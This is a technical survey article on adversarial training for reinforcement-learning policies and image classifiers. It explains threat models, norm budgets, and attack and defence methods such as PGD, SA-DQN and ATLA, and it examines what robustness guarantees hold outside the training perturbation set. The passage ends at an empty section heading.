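# How adversarially trained policies behave under perturbations outside their training range

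## Policies, perturbation sets and adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to withstand deliberate interference with its inputs. The designer chooses a set of changes that an attacker may make, then trains the model on the worst ones an algorithm can find. The method is best known from image classifiers and has spread to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to act in an environment. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps an observation to an action. Real disturbances can fall outside the designer's set, and a policy's good behaviour inside the set does not guarantee good behaviour outside it.

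### The decision problem and its attackers

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a two-wheeled robot that has to stay upright, the state is the tilt of its body and the speed at which the tilt is changing. The actions are forward and backward torque on the wheels, physics determines the transitions, and each time step spent upright earns a reward of 1. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, a robot that never falls has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and one that falls after 50 steps has a return of about 39.5. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

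Many algorithms learn a policy through a Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for every action and picks the action with the highest estimate, which suits Atari video games and other tasks with a small number of distinct actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice for continuous actions such as joint torques, adjusts the policy network directly. Researchers mostly test robust versions of PPO on robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo.

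*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Once a policy is trained, attacks on its observations, its actions and the environment's dynamics matter most. An attacker could falsify a robot's tilt reading (observations), change the torque its motors deliver (actions), or add a load or oil the floor so that the same torque has a different effect (dynamics). Training against changed dynamics has its own theory and literature. A threat model specifies which of these the attacker can change, by how much, how often and with what knowledge. Most adversarial training of policies deals with attacks on observations.

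### Norms and budgets

A perturbation of an observation is a list of numbers, one for each sensor or pixel, and a norm condenses the list into a single size. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. If an attacker shifts the robot's tilt reading by 0.03 and its tilt speed by 0.04, the perturbation has an l-infinity size of 0.04 and an l2 size of 0.05. The budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use, and it defines a perturbation set around each state s:

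$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

Under the l-infinity norm this set is a box, in which every coordinate may move by up to ε whatever the others do.

The size of perturbations must be limited. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the extreme case of an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than half its range. Such an attacker can turn any picture uniform grey, which makes classification impossible.

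Pixel budgets are written as fractions of 255 because ordinary image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that inputs lie between 0 and 1, which makes one grey level equal to 1/255, or about 0.004. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a budget of 1/255 on four Atari games, which lets every pixel move one level up or down. The size of a perturbation also depends on the norm. On a frame of 84 × 84 pixels, a one-level change to every pixel has an l-infinity size of 0.004 and an l2 size of 0.33. MuJoCo budgets apply to normalised sensor readings and differ by task (in the same study, 0.05 for the simulated robot Walker2d and 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper), so they can't be compared with pixel budgets.

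### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, S for the perturbation set, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The inner maximisation represents the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network against it.

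Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, show what one training step involves. The program takes a batch of images and moves each to a random point within 8 levels of the original. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel 2 levels in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed beyond the limit of 8. It repeats this seven times. The procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

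$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

with α as the step size and Π as the pulling back. Only then does the program touch the parameters: it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the altered images and takes an ordinary step downhill. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the loop with one jump of size ε. It is cheaper, but networks that trained on FGSM examples at large ε overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD.

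A small value of the objective is a strong guarantee because it covers every perturbation in S. In practice the value is often far from small. The best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at the training budget. There is also no proof that PGD finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the losses were tightly clustered, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. However well PGD searches, the objective covers only perturbations in S, so any robustness to perturbations outside S is a by-product of training.

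### The state-adversarial decision process

A policy's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, change the inputs it receives next. Early attempts to apply adversarial training to reinforcement learning attacked the agent while it learned, often with poor results. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper this way, with attacks on half of the steps, its return without attacks was 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

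The state-adversarial Markov decision process modifies the standard model by adding a perturbation set B(s) for each state and an adversary ν that picks one element, ν(s), from it. The agent chooses its action from ν(s), while the environment moves on from the true state s. If a balancing robot leans one degree back but the adversary makes its sensor report one degree forward, the wheels drive forward to correct the reported lean, and the body falls further back.

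For any fixed policy, a strongest adversary exists. The agent's side is less tidy. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which some random policies beat every deterministic one, and in which no single policy is best in all states at once. They did prove a limit on the damage:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

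V is the expected return without attack, and Ṽ is the expected return under the strongest adversary. D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how far two action distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. A policy whose actions hardly change anywhere inside B(s) therefore cannot lose much return, unless the constant α is large. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in α and proved a version of the inequality with the constant 2·max|R|/(1 − γ)², where R is the reward, and with an average over states in place of the maximum. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the corrected constant is 20,000, although the return cannot exceed 100. The inequality is still a good reason to penalise changes of action, but it gives a poor estimate of how much an attack will reduce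 the return.

### Three families of robust training

**Penalties on changes within the set.** SA-DQN, from the same 2020 paper, follows directly from that inequality. For each state in a training batch, let a₀ be the action that the network prefers at the true observation. The penalty is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a_0} \big[Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a_0)\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

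The program searches the set for the observation at which a rival action does best against a₀, and training pushes that gap down until a₀ leads by a small margin c throughout the set. This treats each step separately. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, objected that the same small deviation can be harmless in one state and ruinous in another. Their method, WocaR-RL (WocaR-DQN when applied to a Q-network), also learns a worst-case Q-function, without needing a trained attacker. It works out which actions an attacker within the budget could induce in the next state and learns from the lowest value among them, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the highest value of any action. Training then favours actions with a high worst-case value, and penalises changes of output more heavily in states where the choice of action matters most.

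In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build the worst case into the learning of Q-values. They assume that no perturbation in the set changes which action is best. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the optimal robust one, and a standard DQN is fragile because it minimises an average error, which can be small despite large errors in small regions near almost every state. Their CAR-DQN uses the largest error in B(s) for each transition in the batch and gives the worst transitions more weight. Training raises ε from 0 to 1/255 over 4 million steps and holds it there for another half million. In the game BankHeist, a network that minimised the average error scored 1,326 without attack and 27 under PGD, while CAR-DQN scored about 1,356 in both conditions. The assumption that the best action stays the same is plausible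 for a change of one grey level in a video game, but it fails for the balancing robot near the upright position, where tilts of half a degree forward and half a degree back require opposite torques. Li and colleagues show that, apart from a negligible set, exceptions lie within ε of states where two actions tie or the optimal values jump, so a larger ε can allow more exceptions.

**Training against a learned attacker.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, observed that once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process. Its action is the perturbed observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the attacker. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the attacker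 against a frozen agent, then the agent against a frozen attacker, and repeats. This is hard to scale to images, since on an 84 × 84 frame the attacker must choose 7,056 numbers at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, introduced PA-AD, an attack that divides this task between a "director" and an "actor". The director learns which action to steer the agent towards. The actor, which does no learning, uses gradients to compute the perturbation within the budget that pushes the policy furthest towards that action. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the director's learning problem is small. PA-ATLA is alternating training with PA-AD as the attacker. Both ATLA and PA-ATLA train a second learner, which roughly doubles the computation.

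**Training on computed output bounds.** RADIAL-RL, introduced by Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, trains without searching for attacks. It propagates the whole box B(s) through the network layer by layer to obtain lower and upper limits for every Q-value that hold for all observations in the box. If the lower limit of the chosen action lies above the upper limits of all the others, no perturbation in the box can change the choice. The loss penalises overlap between these intervals, scaled by the difference in Q-values, so overlap between two nearly equal actions adds little to the loss. A weight κ mixes this penalty with the ordinary loss. The limits hold only for the ε used to compute them. The division between this family and the penalty methods is not sharp, because SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN can all use computed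 bounds for their inner step, and Andam and colleagues group RADIAL-RL with the penalty methods.

### Gradient attacks and learned attacks

FGSM and PGD compute the perturbation for each time step separately. A learned attacker plans over the whole episode and can accept slightly less damage now to steer the agent into a worse state later. The difference is large even at tiny budgets. Sun and colleagues attacked an undefended DQN playing Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level. A gradient attack lowered the score to −10, and the learned attacker PA-AD lowered it to −21.

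Adversarial training can leave an agent vulnerable to perturbations inside the set used in training. On Ant, a four-legged MuJoCo robot, the strongest ATLA agent had a return of 3,765 under the type of attacker it had trained with, but 220 under PA-AD at the same budget of 0.15. An agent trained against PA-AD had a return of 2,986 under that attack. All of these perturbations lie inside the set. The ATLA agent failed because its training had never found the worst of them, which is different from failing on a perturbation outside the set.

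Most of these methods are several years old and now serve mainly as baselines. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends CAR-DQN to PPO. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) compare their new method with the PPO versions of the SA penalty, RADIAL, ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier studies. WocaR-RL, which had performed best in its own 2022 comparisons, came last of the six methods in all three tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, its worst-case return was −89, compared with 3,796 for the plain SA penalty. The set-up may explain part of WocaR-RL's decline, since they tested each method without the extra SA penalty that earlier work had often added.

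## When an attack counts as outside the training range

The ATLA agent on Ant lost almost all of its return under perturbations that were already in its training set. Researchers need an exact definition of the training range to distinguish such a failure from one caused by perturbations outside it. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) provides one for classifiers because earlier papers had used "unforeseen" loosely. Some applied it to attacks broader than those in training, and others to any attack not used in training, even a weaker one.

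### Source and target threat models

In their definition, a threat model is a function N that gives, for each input x, the set N(x) of inputs the attacker may substitute for it. The set always contains x, so the attacker can leave the input unchanged. The designer trains against a source threat model S, and the attacker at test time uses a target threat model T. The min-max objective minimises the model's adversarial risk, which is the maximum loss within N(x), averaged over inputs. L_S denotes this risk under the source threat model, and L_T denotes it under the target. For attacks on a policy's observations, B(s) replaces N(x), and lost return replaces the loss.

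If the target set T(x) lies inside the source set S(x) for almost every input x, the adversary is foreseen. The target risk is then at most the source risk, because the maximum over a subset can't exceed the maximum over the full set, so low source risk guarantees low target risk. If T(x) strictly contains S(x), the adversary is unforeseen. The target risk is then at least as large as the source risk, and the definition doesn't limit how much larger it can be.

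Many real pairs fit neither description, because each set contains perturbations that the other lacks. Dai and colleagues did not name this case, and they avoided it in their experiments by testing each model on the union of the source set and the new attack, which makes the target a superset of the source set. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) later proved a bound on the difference in risk that holds however the two sets relate. When the sets partially overlap, either risk can be larger. An individual attack is out of range if the target threat model allows it and the source does not.

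The designer can't observe the source risk directly, only its average over the training examples, written L̂. The total gap between this figure and the target risk is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{threat-model gap} = L_T - L_S, \qquad \text{sample gap} = L_S - \hat{L}$$

The sample gap measures how much worse the model does on fresh inputs than on its training inputs, against the same attacker. The threat-model gap measures how much the attacker gains by choosing from a different set of perturbations. For a foreseen adversary, the threat-model gap is zero or negative, so only the sample gap is a concern.

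The threat-model gap varied widely in one of the 2022 experiments. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 classified 47.5% of test images correctly under attack at that budget. When the attacker could go up to 12/255, accuracy fell to 28.1%, a threat-model gap of about 19 percentage points. When the attacker could instead choose between the original attack and one that shifts an image's colours, accuracy stayed at 47.5%. This second target set was also larger than the source, so allowing perturbations outside the training range does not always lower accuracy.

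A perturbation larger than those used in training can cause a policy to take a worse action in the current state, and that action can lead the agent into states it seldom visited in training.

### Ways to leave the range

An attacker can leave the source set in at least five ways.

| What changes | Training set | Attack outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Every pixel moves by up to 1/255 | Every pixel moves by up to 3/255 |
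| Norm or shape | Every value moves by up to 8/255 | One value moves by 0.5 |
| Kind of change | Small numbers added to each pixel | A rotation of the whole frame |
| Number and timing of attacked steps | One disturbance, fixed for the episode | A new disturbance at every step |
| Part of the system | Sensor readings | Motor torque or floor friction |

Whether a change in timing puts an attack outside the training range depends on which timing the policy trained against. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who choose a new perturbation at each step from those who set the environment once per episode. A step-by-step attacker can repeat the same choice throughout, so training against one includes every fixed disturbance of the same size in the range. Training against fixed disturbances does not include changing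 ones. Some methods fall between the two by limiting how fast a disturbance may change. Similarly, an attacker allowed to act at every step may skip some, so that attacker's range includes attacks on fewer steps.

Attacking a different part of the system is a more drastic change. False sensor readings and altered floor friction overlap only in the case where the attacker does nothing, so low risk under false readings guarantees nothing about altered friction beyond performance without an attack.

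The table leaves out the attacker's knowledge of the network because risk is defined as a maximum over the perturbation set, so it already covers an attacker who finds the worst perturbation. Stealing the network's weights helps an attacker search that set but does not enlarge it.

A ball of radius ε contains every smaller ball with the same centre, so low risk throughout the ball guarantees low risk under smaller attacks. Some training, however, does not aim for low risk throughout the ball. In one baseline that Schott and colleagues tested, the attack rescales every perturbation to exactly the same l2 length, so the policy trains only on the ball's surface. Weaker attacks fall inside the ball, but this training does not ensure that the policy is safe against them.

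### New attacks inside the old set

An attack that better searches the same set of perturbations the model trained on is still within the training range, even if its algorithm is new. Papers often report such attacks as out of range. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) lists four attacks as unseen by all its CIFAR-10 models: PGD at 12/255, AutoAttack at 8/255, DeepFool at 8/255, and an l2 attack by Carlini and Wagner with no size limit. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and DeepFool searches for the nearest point at which the classifier changes its answer. For a model trained on l-infinity PGD at 8/255, PGD at 12/255 is out of range, but AutoAttack and DeepFool at 8/255 search the set the model trained on. The Carlini and Wagner attack can be in or out of range, depending on the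 image.

Recent papers still call an attack "unseen" or "unknown" because its algorithm or source network is new. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) treats DeepFool as an unknown attack because the training data contained no DeepFool examples. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trains a detector on two gradient attacks and describes its results on other algorithms as generalisation to unseen attack families. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) lists l-infinity attacks of 8/255 and 12/255 together as "unseen transfer attacks", meaning attacks computed on a different network. The label "unseen" therefore doesn't establish whether an attack left the training range, and readers have to look up the norm and budget to find out.

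Ibrahim and colleagues based their usage on the view that each attack algorithm produces differently distributed inputs. They trained a second network to predict from a perturbation alone which algorithm had produced it. The network favoured the correct algorithm for every attack they tried, including attacks with the same norm and budget. They also showed that a model trained on l2 PGD could become more accurate against PGD while becoming less accurate against another l2 attack. This is good evidence that a network can overfit to the search used in its training, as the ATLA agent did.

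The two failures are still worth separating because they have different remedies. A stronger search during training addresses the first, but it does not add perturbations of 12/255 to a set that stops at 8/255. A certificate at 8/255, which is a proved lower bound on performance, covers every algorithm that stays within 8/255, including those not yet invented, but it gives no guarantee at 12/255. The split into two gaps has no term for poor search, because both of its risks use the true maximum. A designer who estimates the source risk with a weak attack therefore starts from a figure that is too low, and may later attribute the excess loss to a change of threat model.

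### Norm balls that do not nest

A change of norm is harder to classify, because size in one norm only loosely limits size in another. For a perturbation δ of d numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An attacker who moves a single value by 0.5 produces one with an l2 size of 0.5. The second perturbation is less than a third as large by l2 size, but it lies far outside the l-infinity ball used in training, since 0.5 is about 16 times 8/255.

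The l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains the l2 ball only if the l2 radius is at most 0.031, and lies inside it only if that radius is at least 1.74. At radii in between, including the usual l2 budget of 0.5, the two balls partly overlap. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, note that researchers in practice choose budgets so that no ball contains another. The l1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute values of all the changes, would need a radius of about 96 to contain the l-infinity ball, and the common budget is 12.

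In their measurements, partial overlap between the training and attack perturbations predicted little about accuracy. A classifier trained at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm had an accuracy of 48.1% under attack in that norm. Its accuracy was higher, at 59.8%, under l2 attacks of size 0.5, even though these included perturbations that training had left out. Under l1 attacks of size 12, it fell to 7.7%. A budget of 12 lets the attacker change a dozen values all the way from 0 to 1, which is very different from a faint change spread over the whole image.

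Training against attacks in two norms also covers some attacks in a third. Croce and Hein calculate that the union of the l1 ball of radius 12 and the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains an l2 ball of radius at most 0.22. A model that resists every attack in the union therefore also resists l2 attacks up to about that size, which is less than half the usual l2 limit.

The mismatch grows with the number of inputs. For an 84 × 84 game frame, the factor √d is 84. For the balancing robot, which has two sensor readings, it is 1.41, and the box and the circle nearly coincide. Changing the norm may therefore be less of a problem for policies that read a few sensors than results from image classifiers suggest.

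### When robustness is a fair demand

A strong enough attack defeats any model, so failure against one reveals little about the training. For classifiers, one natural limit is the point at which the correct answer changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that turns x into a recognisable member of another class. If the training budget exceeds ε*(x), training rewards the model for giving a wrong answer. The model becomes excessively invariant, meaning that its output stays the same even when the correct answer has changed.

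*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No perturbation can change its output, so it is perfectly robust in the usual sense but useless. The paper also shows why choosing the radius carefully doesn't solve the problem. In a photograph of a tennis ball beside a strawberry, a nearly invisible change had an l2 size of 24.3, while removing the tennis ball had a size of 23.2. Any l2 radius large enough to include the nearly invisible change therefore also includes the removal of the ball. A different distance measure would help only if it matched human judgement, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

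To test whether robust models have this fault, the researchers used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each digit, a program searched the training images of other digits for a close match, allowing small rotations and shifts, then moved the original towards that match within a fixed l-infinity budget. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results. At a budget of 0.4, they agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

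A model certified as 87% accurate for all perturbations up to 0.4 matched the human labels on 63% of the automatically generated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it guarantees only that the model keeps the original label, which had become wrong for many of these images.

Excessive invariance also extends to larger perturbations than the robustness that causes it. A model trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4, but one trained at only 0.2 was worse than an undefended model at noticing real changes of digit at 0.3 and above. MNIST is an unusually simple dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues chose it because no other vision task had models robust at such large budgets. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which l-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. A test at 12/255 is well below that level, but it is doubtful whether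 models should be robust at 32/255.

Observation attacks on a policy have a similar limit, and the policy can reach it sooner. Suppose two true states lie a distance d apart and require opposite actions. An attacker with a budget of d/2 can report the midpoint in both. A policy that acts only on the current reading must then behave the same way in both states, so it is wrong in at least one. For the balancing robot near upright, half a degree of sensor error is enough to hide which way it leans. A policy with a memory of earlier readings might still infer the direction.

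The effect of an attack also depends on where it happens. Schott and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open terrain, the agent can lose nearly all of its sensory information and recover a few steps later. If an attacker completely corrupts its observations or movements on the bridge, crossing becomes practically impossible, even with unlimited training. If there is a slightly longer route, a robust policy should take it, and attacks near the bridge are useful training. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent learns nothing from an attack that strong. In a grid world of this type, a standard robust planning method with a large uncertainty set produced an agent that stayed away from the goal altogether.

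One criterion for an acceptable attack compares three returns: the best possible without an attack, the best possible under the worst attack in the set, and the best that a policy adapted to the given attack could achieve. The attack preserves reward at level α if the third return is at least the second plus a fraction α of the difference between the first two. If the first two returns are 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, an adapted policy must still be able to reach 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The condition applies to each state and action separately, so it can permit strong attacks in the open and only weak ones on a bridge.

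*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies a simpler test to whole environments. It requires robustness only in feasible environments, which are those where some policy can achieve a return of at least λ. In the paper's example, a robot has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which, and is penalized for a failed attempt. One cabinet is locked. An unrestricted adversary can put the bowl in the locked cabinet, and as a result the robot sometimes doesn't reach for the bowl, even though in real use it would always be in a cabinet that opens.

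Both criteria depend on the best achievable return, which is seldom known outside small problems. Schott and colleagues replace it with the estimated return of a slowly updated copy of the policy in training, but the designer still has to choose α or λ. Even a rough estimate helps explain why a policy loses return. If a policy's return falls from 100 to 40 under an out-of-range attack, and a fresh policy trained against that attack reaches 45, most of the loss comes from the difficulty of the task. If the fresh policy reaches 90, most of the loss comes from the mismatch between source and target.

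## What can be guaranteed outside the training set

The min-max objective does not account for perturbations outside the training set, so two policies with the same score, and even the same certificate, can behave very differently just past its edge. The same is true of robust optimisation in general, which chooses decisions by their worst case over an uncertainty set. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) note in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that the worst-case cost of a robust decision is "uncontrolled" beyond the radius chosen for the set.

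### Equal inside the set, different outside it

A state's margin is the distance from its true observation to the nearest one at which the policy would choose a different action. Suppose that policy A has a margin of 0.11 in every state it visits, that policy B's margins are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.50, and that every change of action is an error. An attacker with the training budget of 0.10 can't cause an error in either policy. With a budget of 0.12, the attacker can cause an error in every state A visits, but only in the 5% of B's states where the margin is below 0.12 (0.02/0.40).

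B is still far from safe, although a classifier with the same margins would be 95% accurate. If one error ends the episode and the steps are independent, B survives 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At a budget of 0.20, B errs in a quarter of its states, so its chance of surviving 20 steps falls to about 0.3%.

The training methods described earlier give little reason to prefer B. Once the preferred action is safe throughout the set, with a lead of c for SA-DQN, neither SA-DQN nor RADIAL-RL rewards a wider margin. A lead of c at the edge still protects the policy slightly beyond it. If the lead can shrink by at most L per unit of perturbation, the action can't change until the perturbation is c/L beyond the edge. With c = 1 and L = 50, that is an extra 0.02. How far the robustness extends therefore depends on how smooth the network is outside the set.

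### Smoothness and the variation bound

Dai and colleagues made the appeal to smoothness precise for classifiers. They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a top classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h over a threat model N is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed inputs, averaged over the data:

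$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

The bound also needs two Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If this constant is at most σ for the top classifier and ρ for the loss, then for any source S and any target T that contains it,

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Both S(x) and T(x) contain the unperturbed input x. Moving from x to the worst point of T(x) changes the features by at most their variation over T(x), the class scores by at most σ times that variation, and the loss by at most ρσ times that variation. The loss at x is no higher than the worst loss in S(x). Averaging over inputs gives the result.

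The only member of S(x) this argument uses is x itself. The right-hand side is therefore the same whether the source set extends to 8/255 or contains only the clean image. Adversarial training can improve the guarantee only indirectly, by lowering the source risk and by producing features that vary little.

A designer who doesn't know T can't measure V(h,T) either. Dai and colleagues get round this with an expansion function ψ, which converts variation on the source into a limit on variation on the target. It must be increasing, with ψ(v) ≥ v, must approach zero as v does, and must satisfy V(h,T) ≤ ψ(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor that the chosen type of network can represent. If such a function exists, then

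$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,\psi\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

Because ψ is increasing, the designer can lower this limit by training for small variation on the source, without knowing T. Variation regularisation does this by adding a penalty, and it raised accuracy under several attacks outside the training set.

For a linear feature extractor, h(x) = Wx + b, the expansion function is easy to find. A perturbation δ changes the features by Wδ wherever x is, so doubling the perturbation doubles the change. If S and T are balls of the same norm with radii ε₁ and ε₂,

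$$V(h,T) = \frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1}\,V(h,S)$$

Increasing the l-infinity radius from 8/255 to 12/255 multiplies the variation by exactly 1.5. Changing the norm can increase the variation more. The l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains an l2 ball of the same radius, so adding l2 perturbations of size 0.5 multiplies the variation by at most 0.5 ÷ (8/255), or about 16. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists whenever the target is the union of two such norm balls. Their proof assumes a limit on W's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that W stretches any direction.

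For a deep network, the premise that ψ exists can fail. Consider a data point at 0, a training range from −0.1 to 0.1, and a single rectified linear unit, the most common building block of such networks, which computes max(0, 50(x − 0.1)). Its output is constant over the whole training range and rises steeply just past 0.1. The source variation is zero and the target variation is not, so no function with ψ(0) = 0 can connect them. Adversarial training encourages a network's output to be flat only inside the training range.

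Trained networks seem to behave better than this constructed case. Dai and colleagues trained 15 copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 for each of two source norms, with and without their penalty, and measured variation on 315 saved versions per norm. In all four source-target pairs they tried, including a doubling from 8/255 to 16/255, target variation stayed below a straight line of modest slope. They suggest this happens because the networks are piecewise linear, although the unit above is piecewise linear too. The measurements are evidence that ordinary training rarely produces a network that bends right at the edge of the set. They don't establish that an expansion function exists, which Dai and colleagues leave open. Dai and colleagues also note that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss poorly.

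A further difficulty, which matters more for policies, is that the theorem applies to a loss that changes gradually, such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, while an action is either right or wrong. Policy A's Q-function could be very smooth, with the values of its two best actions slowly converging and crossing at 0.11, and the attacker would still flip every action at 0.12. A limit on how far the outputs move protects the action only if the preferred action's value starts far enough above the others.

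### From changed actions to lost return

The inequality of Zhang and colleagues, which limits a policy's lost return to α times a total variation distance, holds for any perturbation set, so a designer could apply it to a set larger than the one used in training. The difficulty is the size of the constant:

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

At a discount of 0.99 this is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802 times the largest reward, close to the corrected constant of Andam and colleagues. With rewards between 0 and 1, an attack can remove at most the maximum return of 100, so the inequality is informative only if the distance is below about 0.005. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the distance must be below 0.0005.

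For a policy that chooses among a few actions at random, a distance of 0.005 lets the attacker shift at most half a percentage point of probability from some actions to others. Many policies for continuous control instead draw each torque from a normal distribution around a mean computed by the network. For one torque, a distance of 0.005 lets the attacker move the mean by about 1.25% of one standard deviation. In a deterministic policy, the distance in each state is either 0 or 1. The corrected version averages the distance over visited states, so for such a policy it is informative only if the attack changes the action in fewer than 0.5% of them. At a budget of 0.12, the attack changes policy B's action in 5% of visited states, which gives a bound of 1,000 on lost return when the most that can be lost is 100.

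This strictness comes partly from the looseness of the bound. In the harshest possible task, one wrong action forfeits all reward from that step on. If an attacker causes a wrong action with probability 0.005 at each step, the expected return is 0.995/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67. The loss is therefore about 33, while the bound allows a loss of 100. The rest of the strictness comes from the long horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound with the corrected constant is informative only when the distance is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 at a discount of 0.9 and shrinks towards zero as the discount approaches 1.

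Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, extended the inequality into a bound with an explicit dependence on the budget:

$$\text{lost return} \;\le\; \alpha\,c\,\tilde{L}\,\varepsilon$$

Here L̃ is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, calculated by multiplying one number per layer, and c depends on how the policy turns network outputs into action probabilities. For a policy with a softmax output, the standard choice for discrete actions, c is 1/4. The bound holds at every ε, whatever budget the designer used in training, so it is a guarantee outside the training set.

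The bound is also very weak. At a discount of 0.99 and rewards up to 1, αc is about 5,000, so the bound is below 100 only if L̃ε is below 0.02. A network of three layers that each contribute a factor of 3 has L̃ = 27, which limits ε to about 0.0007, a fifth of one grey level. Pedley and colleagues use the inequality mainly for comparison. Deleting weights from a network can only lower L̃, so pruning never makes the guarantee worse. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose in practice.

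### Finite-gain bounds

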